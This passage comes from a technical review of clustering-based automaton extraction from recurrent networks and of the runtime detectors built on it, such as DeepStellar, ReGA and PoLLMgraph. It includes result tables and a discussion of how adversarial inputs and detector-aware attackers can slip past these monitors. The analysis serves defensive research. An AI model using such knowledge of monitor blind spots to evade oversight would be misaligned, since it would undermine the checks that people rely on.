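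Transitions are even sparser. The same recordings covered 23.5% of the known transitions on the (3,10) grid, 0.8% on the (6,10) grid and 0.1% on the (6,20) grid. Probabilities estimated from so few repetitions are unreliable, which is a problem for detectors that use them.

With k-means, the number of clusters plays the same role as the number of cells. The film-review detector and ReGA use few clusters to avoid empty states, but this risks grouping hidden states whose differences matter for detection.

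### Attacks leave the usual states or transitions

A detector that uses only the abstract trace and the network's answer can't distinguish two inputs that share both. Suppose an attacker changes the first word of a favourable review, and the network then passes through the same clusters as it would for an ordinary unfavourable review. The answer is wrong, but nothing in the trace is unusual. To detect the mistake, the detector would need to compare the words with the trace, which is close to solving the original classification problem again.

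DeepStellar's coverage figures give some idea of how far adversarial recordings stray. The table extends the comparison on the (3,10) grid to two finer grids. It lists the share of known cells that the 100 ordinary recordings visited alone, with 1,100 slightly altered recordings added, and with 1,100 adversarial recordings added instead.

| Grid | Ordinary only | With slightly altered | With adversarial |
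|---|---|---|---|
| (3,10) | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| (6,10) | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| (6,20) | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |

On the (3,10) grid, the attacks ranged no more widely than the harmless alterations, but on the finer grids they reached about twice as many additional cells. This partly supports the assumption, though Du and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have covered more cells only because their transcripts were further from the original words. The counts also combine 1,100 recordings, so they don't show whether any single attack looked strange. On the (6,20) grid, where the gap was clearest, DeepStellar's detector performed at chance.

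The table includes only cells that the training data had visited. Outside them, the adversarial recordings entered at most 0.2% of the cells within three steps. That figure comes from the (6,20) grid, which has 64 million cells, so it could still mean thousands of cells.

Rare but legitimate inputs can leave the usual states as well. A speaker with an unfamiliar accent or a reviewer with an odd style may take the network through transitions that no training input produced. Longer inputs are also more likely to contain a new transition. If each step of a normal input has a 0.1% chance of being one, a 20-word review has a 2% chance of containing at least one, but a recording with 200 steps has an 18% chance. A detector that raised an alarm at every new transition would flag nearly a fifth of normal recordings of that length.

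A detector tested only against attackers who were unaware of it may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Which detector relies on which assumption

Several methods avoid one of these assumptions or replace it with another, so the same flaw in the clusters can ruin one detector and hardly affect another.

| Method | Nearby hidden states behave alike | Current state predicts the next | Normal inputs revisit states | Attacks depart from usual states or moves |
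|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a k-means DFA, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, together with the next symbol | When building the DFA | No, but the DFA must be right where the network errs |
| DeepStellar, Du and colleagues | Partly: a cell should hold similar vectors | No | Yes, strongly | Yes, compared with references that get the same answer |
| DeepCover, Golshanrad and Faghih | Yes | Hardly | Yes, above all the final state | Predicts ordinary errors, not attacks |
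| Film-review PFA, Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but it can split a cluster by history | Yes, made easier by few clusters | No, but altered reviews must end where both labels are likely |
| Trigger detector, Fan and colleagues | Probably, to choose candidate words | Probably, to choose candidate words | Not in its final test | No, but the trigger must affect many inputs |
| Marble, Du and colleagues | Yes, after splitting states that mix robust and fragile behaviour | Not for the output right after a word | Yes, for each state and synonym group | Estimates robustness, not attacks |
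| LUNA's test on altered sentences, Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through improbable transitions |
| PoLLMgraph, Zhu and colleagues | Yes | In the Markov chain version only | Yes | False answers must visit different states or make different moves |
| ReGA, Wei and colleagues | Yes | For the transition part of the score | Yes, made easier by few clusters | Yes, through unsafe states or rare moves |

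## Experiments on whether hidden states form meaningful clusters

With regular languages, researchers can directly test whether hidden states in the same cluster play the same role, because the true automaton gives the correct state after every symbol. They can compare that state with the cluster that contains the network's hidden state. Muškardin and colleagues made this comparison for 1,350 networks. Earlier researchers mostly inspected plots of hidden states, or extracted an automaton and checked whether it was correct.

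### Clusters that shift on long strings

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted DFAs by clustering the hidden states of networks trained on regular languages. According to Muškardin and colleagues, they examined the hidden states by eye and judged them to be well separated. But Omlin and Giles reported that their algorithm could extract different DFAs from the same network, all consistent with the training set. One successful extraction therefore doesn't show that the hidden states have a single natural grouping.

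*Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) reported that second-order networks tend to form clusters, but that the clusters become unstable as the test strings get longer. A small error at each step would have this effect. Suppose a cluster lies at 0.9, the boundary with the next cluster is at 0.5, and the hidden state drifts towards that boundary by 0.002 per symbol. After 15 symbols it has moved by only 0.03, but after 200 it has reached the boundary.

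Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep small errors in the hidden states from adding up. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (Das and Mozer, 1993) describes how the modified network moves each hidden state to the nearest corner of a cube before reading the next symbol. For example, the vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) becomes (1, 0, 1). Because the network is designed to form these clusters, they are not evidence that ordinary training produces them. Anyone building a detector on this method would also have to train the network this way from the start.

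Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast between short and long strings in 2017. They trained second-order networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, extracted DFAs with k-means, and tested both on strings of 200 symbols. The table shows the share of strings classified correctly at different points in training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. (Their table calls the figures errors, but their text treats them as accuracies.)

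| Grammar | Epochs | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | DFA, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 70 | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Grammar 4 forbids 000, which appears in nearly every random string of 200 symbols. The network accepted more than 99% of the strings it should have rejected, while its DFA rejected them. The clusters evidently captured the right states on short strings, and the network presumably failed to stay in them on long ones. A detector built from short inputs could therefore raise alarms on long but harmless ones. Here the alarms would have been useful, because the network's answers were wrong.

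Wang and colleagues also found that an incorrect DFA can classify long strings more accurately than the network it was extracted from. They trained two networks with only nine hidden units each, one on grammar 3 and one on grammar 4. Both networks classified all the short test strings correctly, while their DFAs classified 93% and 98% correctly. As the strings grew to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the DFAs made fewer. However, the share of invalid strings also grew with length, so a DFA that wrongly rejected some valid strings had fewer chances to make that mistake.

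Wang and colleagues used the silhouette coefficient to measure how well the clusters were separated. It compares a vector's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. Separation was poor and erratic when the number of clusters, $K$, was below six, and changed little above that. They explain that extra clusters mostly collect outliers, which the minimisation step later merges into other states. A large $K$ is therefore safe for extracting a DFA. Detectors that use a Markov chain or compare sets of visited clusters have no minimisation step, so the outlier clusters remain as separate states.

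### What a plot of hidden states can show

In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, Hou and Zhou (2018) tested whether the hidden states of networks with gates also form clusters. They plotted 400 hidden states from each of four kinds of network using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. The points formed clear groups, about 9 to 11 in three of the plots, and Hou and Zhou concluded that gated networks also have a natural tendency to cluster.

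The plots are weaker evidence than they look. One of the two artificial tasks was to recognise the string 0110 among strings of four symbols, with 100 test strings. This gives 400 hidden states, the same as the number of points plotted, so the plots probably come from this task. Such strings have only 30 different prefixes (2 of one symbol, 4 of two, 8 of three and 16 of four), and the same prefix always produces the same hidden state. At most 30 of the 400 points would then be distinct, and many would coincide even in a network with no tendency to cluster.

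### Labelling each hidden state with an automaton state

Muškardin and colleagues used 59 languages. Five came from earlier work, including Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 7 and a model of a server for the messaging protocol MQTT. They randomly generated the others as 30 DFAs and 24 Moore machines, with 5 to 12 states each. Moore machines are automata that can give more than two different outputs.

For each language, Muškardin and colleagues trained LSTM networks, GRU networks and two kinds of Elman network. One kind of Elman network used tanh and the other used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained two networks of each kind at each of three sizes, for a total of 1,416 networks. Each network trained on 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols until it had classified the validation strings perfectly for three epochs in a row. The researchers then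 kept the 1,350 networks that scored at least 80% on further strings.

They labelled the hidden states as follows:

1. Put the network in its initial hidden state and the true automaton in its initial state, and record the two as a pair.
2. Feed the next symbol to both.
3. Record the new hidden state together with the new automaton state.
4. Continue to the end of the string, then repeat with the other validation strings.

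For grammar 5 and the string 0110, this produces five pairs. The automaton states are, in order, "both even", "odd 0s", "both odd", "odd 0s" and "both even". If the clusters are meaningful, the hidden state after 01 should not share a cluster with those after 0 or 011. The 2,000 validation strings gave about 10,000 different hidden states per network.

### Separating the states with flat boundaries

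Before looking for clusters, Muškardin and colleagues tested whether flat boundaries could divide the hidden states into regions, one for each automaton state. They trained two standard classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, on the labelled pairs. Linear discriminant analysis treats the hidden states for each automaton state as a cloud and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. Logistic regression fits weights that turn a hidden state into a probability for each automaton state.

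Linear discriminant analysis separated the automaton states perfectly in 74% of the networks, and logistic regression did so in 91%. Most networks therefore carried enough information for a simple classifier to tell the automaton states apart. However, each classifier did little better than chance on at least one network.

Hidden states can be separable by automaton state without forming clusters, as Muškardin and colleagues point out. If hidden states were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with those for one automaton state below 0.5 and those for another above, a boundary at 0.5 would separate them perfectly. But a clustering method would find no gap between the two groups, and a tiny change could move a hidden state near 0.5 across the boundary.

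Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, obtained a less favourable result. They trained networks on about 500 regular languages, whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states, and tried to predict the DFA state from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFAs grew. Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Even a deliberately oversized nonlinear classifier always made some errors on its own training data, which suggests that the networks had not kept all the DFA states distinct.

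Michalenko and colleagues then merged automaton states one pair at a time, each time trying every possible pair and choosing the one that made prediction most accurate. Merging always makes prediction easier, since a classifier can't be wrong when only one group is left, so they compared their merges with random ones. Their method needed fewer merges than random merging to reach 90% accuracy, and usually only a few states had to be combined.

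The merged states often had similar roles. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge both processed a run of the letters *a* to *d*, apparently in different parts of the address. A network that fails to distinguish these parts may accept an incomplete address, like the ones without an @ sign that Weiss and colleagues found. Its hidden states for the two parts would also share clusters, so a detector based on those clusters could not detect the error.

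Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 training strings per language, a fiftieth as many as Muškardin and colleagues. This may explain much of the difference between their results, but the languages and networks they studied also differed.

### A score for mixed clusters

A clustering method does not see the automaton states. To judge its clusters afterwards, Muškardin and colleagues calculate how thoroughly each one mixes different states. If the true automaton has $N$ states, and $p_q$ is the share of a cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state $q$, the cluster's ambiguity is

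$$-\sum_{q} p_q \log_N p_q$$

where a state that does not occur in the cluster adds nothing. This is the entropy of the cluster, a standard measure of uncertainty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A cluster scores 0 if all its hidden states belong to one automaton state, and 1 if they are spread equally over all of them.

For example, two clusters from a network for grammar 5, which has four automaton states, might contain 90 and 10 hidden states. All 90 in the first cluster are for "both even", so its ambiguity is 0. The second has five for "odd 0s" and five for "both odd". Each half contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_4\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$, so its ambiguity is 0.5. The plain average over the two clusters is 0.25, but the average weighted by cluster size is only 0.05, because 90% of the hidden states are in the first cluster. Muškardin and colleagues call a clustering perfect if its weighted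 ambiguity is zero.

The ambiguity score does not penalise using several clusters for the same automaton state. A method that gave every hidden state its own cluster would score a perfect 0 without grouping anything, so the number of clusters matters as much as the ambiguity.

### Four clustering methods

Muškardin and colleagues compared k-means with three methods that look for dense regions:

- Mean shift moves each point repeatedly towards the densest area near it, and groups the points that arrive at the same peak. A setting called the bandwidth determines how far it looks.
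- DBSCAN starts from points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius and joins overlapping neighbourhoods, so its clusters can have any shape.
- OPTICS works similarly but depends much less on the choice of radius.

They set $k$ for k-means to various multiples of the number of states in the true automaton. The table shows averages over the 1,350 networks. To save time, they ran OPTICS and mean shift on a quarter of the hidden states, about 2,500 per network.

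| Method and setting | Clusters | Weighted ambiguity | Perfect clusterings |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, as many clusters as states | 8.5 | 0.395 | 4% |
| k-means, twice as many | 16 | 0.200 | 15% |
| k-means, four times as many | 33 | 0.068 | 32% |
| k-means, eight times as many | 67 | 0.018 | 58% |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.5 | 200 | 0.179 | 27% |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 47% |
| OPTICS, default settings | 156 | 0.134 | 1% |
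| Mean shift, estimated bandwidth | 1.35 | 0.878 | 6% |
| Mean shift, half the bandwidth | 37 | 0.073 | 28% |
| Mean shift, a quarter | 136 | 0.011 | 96% |
| Mean shift, an eighth | 391 | 0.005 | 99% |

Muškardin and colleagues conclude that their results support the clustering hypothesis in most cases, provided the analyst chooses suitable settings. For example, mean shift went from almost useless to almost perfect when they divided the software's suggested bandwidth by four.

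The results gave little support to the strict version of the hypothesis, that hidden states form one cluster for each state of the smallest DFA. When k-means used exactly as many clusters as the DFA had states, the clustering was perfect for only 4% of the networks. Even that figure may be too high, because the results list a similar number of perfect clusterings with one cluster fewer than there are DFA states, which is possible only if a state is missing from the sample. K-means can miss clusters that exist, but the other methods also needed many more clusters than DFA states to get low ambiguity.

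This fits what Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland reported in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989). Their network's hidden states came to match the states of a grammar when it had as few hidden units as possible, but a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without such a match. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from their perfect clusterings were all larger than necessary, but a minimisation algorithm could reduce them to the true automaton.

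Some of the best scores may be nearly trivial because the clusters are so small. With an eighth of the estimated bandwidth, mean shift divided 2,500 hidden states into 391 clusters on average, about six states per cluster, and into 1,448 clusters for one network. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their conclusion. The result with a quarter of the bandwidth is more convincing because its clusters contained about 18 hidden states on average, but mean shift still produced 16 clusters for each automaton state.

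Muškardin and colleagues regard k-means with eight clusters per state as a reasonable compromise. It failed to find a perfect clustering for 42% of the networks, but usually came close. The average ambiguity was 0.018. For an automaton with eight states, this would result if about 5% of the hidden states were in clusters split evenly between two automaton states and the rest were in pure clusters. In the worst network the ambiguity was 0.67. Because of such cases, they warn against relying on the hypothesis alone in safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving. They suggest combining clusters with probabilistic automata, as Dong and colleagues did for film reviews.

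The low scores for OPTICS may come from how unassigned points were counted. Its clusters had an average ambiguity of only 0.006, but the weighted average was 0.134. One mixed cluster among 156 nearly pure ones would produce these figures if it had an ambiguity of about 0.94 and contained 14% of the hidden states. OPTICS and DBSCAN leave isolated points unassigned, and the software gives them all the same label, so the calculation may have counted them as one cluster. If so, OPTICS found good clusters but left about one in seven hidden states unassigned. A detector would need a rule for these states other than treating them all as suspicious.

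### Differences between kinds of network

GRU networks had the lowest ambiguity for every clustering method, and ReLU networks had the highest on average. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh helps because it keeps every hidden value between −1 and 1, which pushes large values together near the ends of this range. ReLU has no upper limit, which is why Marzouk had left ReLU networks out of his extraction experiments.

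Of the 313 GRU networks, 278 had hidden states that flat boundaries could separate perfectly. For these 278, the ambiguity of k-means clustering with eight clusters per state never exceeded 0.034. The ambiguity was zero for at least three quarters of all 313 networks.

Hou and Zhou got different results for GRU networks. They counted how many clusters an extracted DFA needed to reach a given accuracy on the 0110 task and on the language without 000. They also tested the minimal gated unit (MGU), a recurrent network with a single gate. They averaged each count over five networks.

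| Network | Clusters for 100% accuracy on 0110 | Clusters for 70% accuracy on "no 000" |
|---|---|---|
| MGU | 6 | 13.6 |
| Elman | 11 | 72.2 |
| GRU | 11.2 | more than 159 |
| LSTM | 14.6 | 31.8 |

Three of the five GRU networks never reached 70% on the second task, even with 200 clusters, although the true automaton has only four states. Hou and Zhou measured the accuracy of a DFA that keeps only the most frequent transitions, while Muškardin and colleagues measured the purity of the clusters, so the two rankings may differ. But the rankings show that it isn't safe to assume GRU networks cluster well when choosing a network to monitor.

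Ambiguity seems to depend more consistently on how well a network has learned its task. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues plotted, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for Elman, −0.96 for LSTM and −0.90 for GRU networks. They report that ambiguity stays constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols if the network remains accurate on them. The instability that Zeng and colleagues observed may therefore be limited to networks that also start to make mistakes on long strings.

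### Networks built from automata and then disturbed

Muškardin and colleagues also asked whether the starting point of training affects the clusters. For each DFA, they calculated the weights of an Elman network that imitates it exactly. The network has one hidden unit for each transition of the DFA. After each symbol, the unit for the transition just taken has a value close to 1, and the others have values close to −1. Grammar 5 has four states and two symbols, so the hidden states of its network form eight tight clusters, two for each state of the DFA.

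They then added random noise to the weights, which disturbed the transitions, and trained the network again. This left 95 networks with perfect accuracy. Flat boundaries separated the automaton states in 92 of them, and k-means with eight clusters per state was perfect for 90. Mean shift with a quarter of the estimated bandwidth was perfect for 93 and needed 25 clusters on average, compared with 136 for the networks trained from scratch. OPTICS was perfect for three.

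The DFAs in this experiment had about 28 transitions on average, so 25 clusters is close to one per transition. Retraining seems to have preserved the original arrangement or restored it. Training therefore need not destroy good clusters, but this experiment does not show that it would create them from random weights.

The comparison with the first experiment is also uneven. All 95 networks used tanh, had a single layer and were perfectly accurate, while the 1,350 networks included other designs and some that were only 80% accurate. Measuring the effect of the starting weights alone would require comparing the 95 networks with equally accurate tanh networks of the same size that started from random weights.

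### From random strings to reviews and attacks

Film reviews and speech have no true automaton against which to calculate the ambiguity of a detector's clusters. Hou and Zhou instead trained networks on IMDB film reviews, grouped the hidden states into two clusters, and listed the words that moved the automaton from one to the other. Words such as "wonderful" and "spectacular" mostly led to the favourable state, though "painful" and "corruption" also appeared on that list.

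For the MGU networks, the automaton agreed with the network on 75% of reviews, even though Hou and Zhou built it from the same 200 reviews. They tried up to 20 clusters and found that small numbers worked better. Two clusters can show that the hidden state tracks whether a review sounds favourable so far, but not whether finer clusters have a consistent meaning. A better test would be to write pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and check whether they pass through the same clusters more often than unrelated sentences with the same label.

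The networks also differed in size. Muškardin and colleagues avoided very large networks, and theirs had at most about a hundred hidden numbers per layer. The film-review and speech networks had hundreds or thousands, which DeepStellar reduced to between two and six. Muškardin and colleagues clustered the full vectors, so we can't tell from their results whether such a reduction would keep the automaton states separate.

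Having several pure clusters for one automaton state is harmless if an analyst then minimises the automaton, but it can be a problem for a detector. Suppose clusters 3 and 7 both represent "both odd", and normal inputs nearly always pass through cluster 3. A detector that compares sets of visited clusters would flag an ordinary string that reaches cluster 7 as unusual, even though the network is in the right state and will give the right answer.

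Most importantly, these experiments used ordinary strings. Ambiguity is an average over the hidden states that such strings produce, so it may not describe the states produced by an attacker's atypical inputs. Muškardin and colleagues did not report separate scores for misclassified strings.

This test would also be possible with regular languages. One could take the single-symbol edits that Wang and colleagues used to fool their networks in 2018, and label the hidden states of each edited string with the true automaton. If the network had moved into a mixed cluster or away from all clusters, a detector could catch the error. If it had made a common transition into a pure cluster for the wrong state, the detector would miss the error, however low the ambiguity was on ordinary strings.
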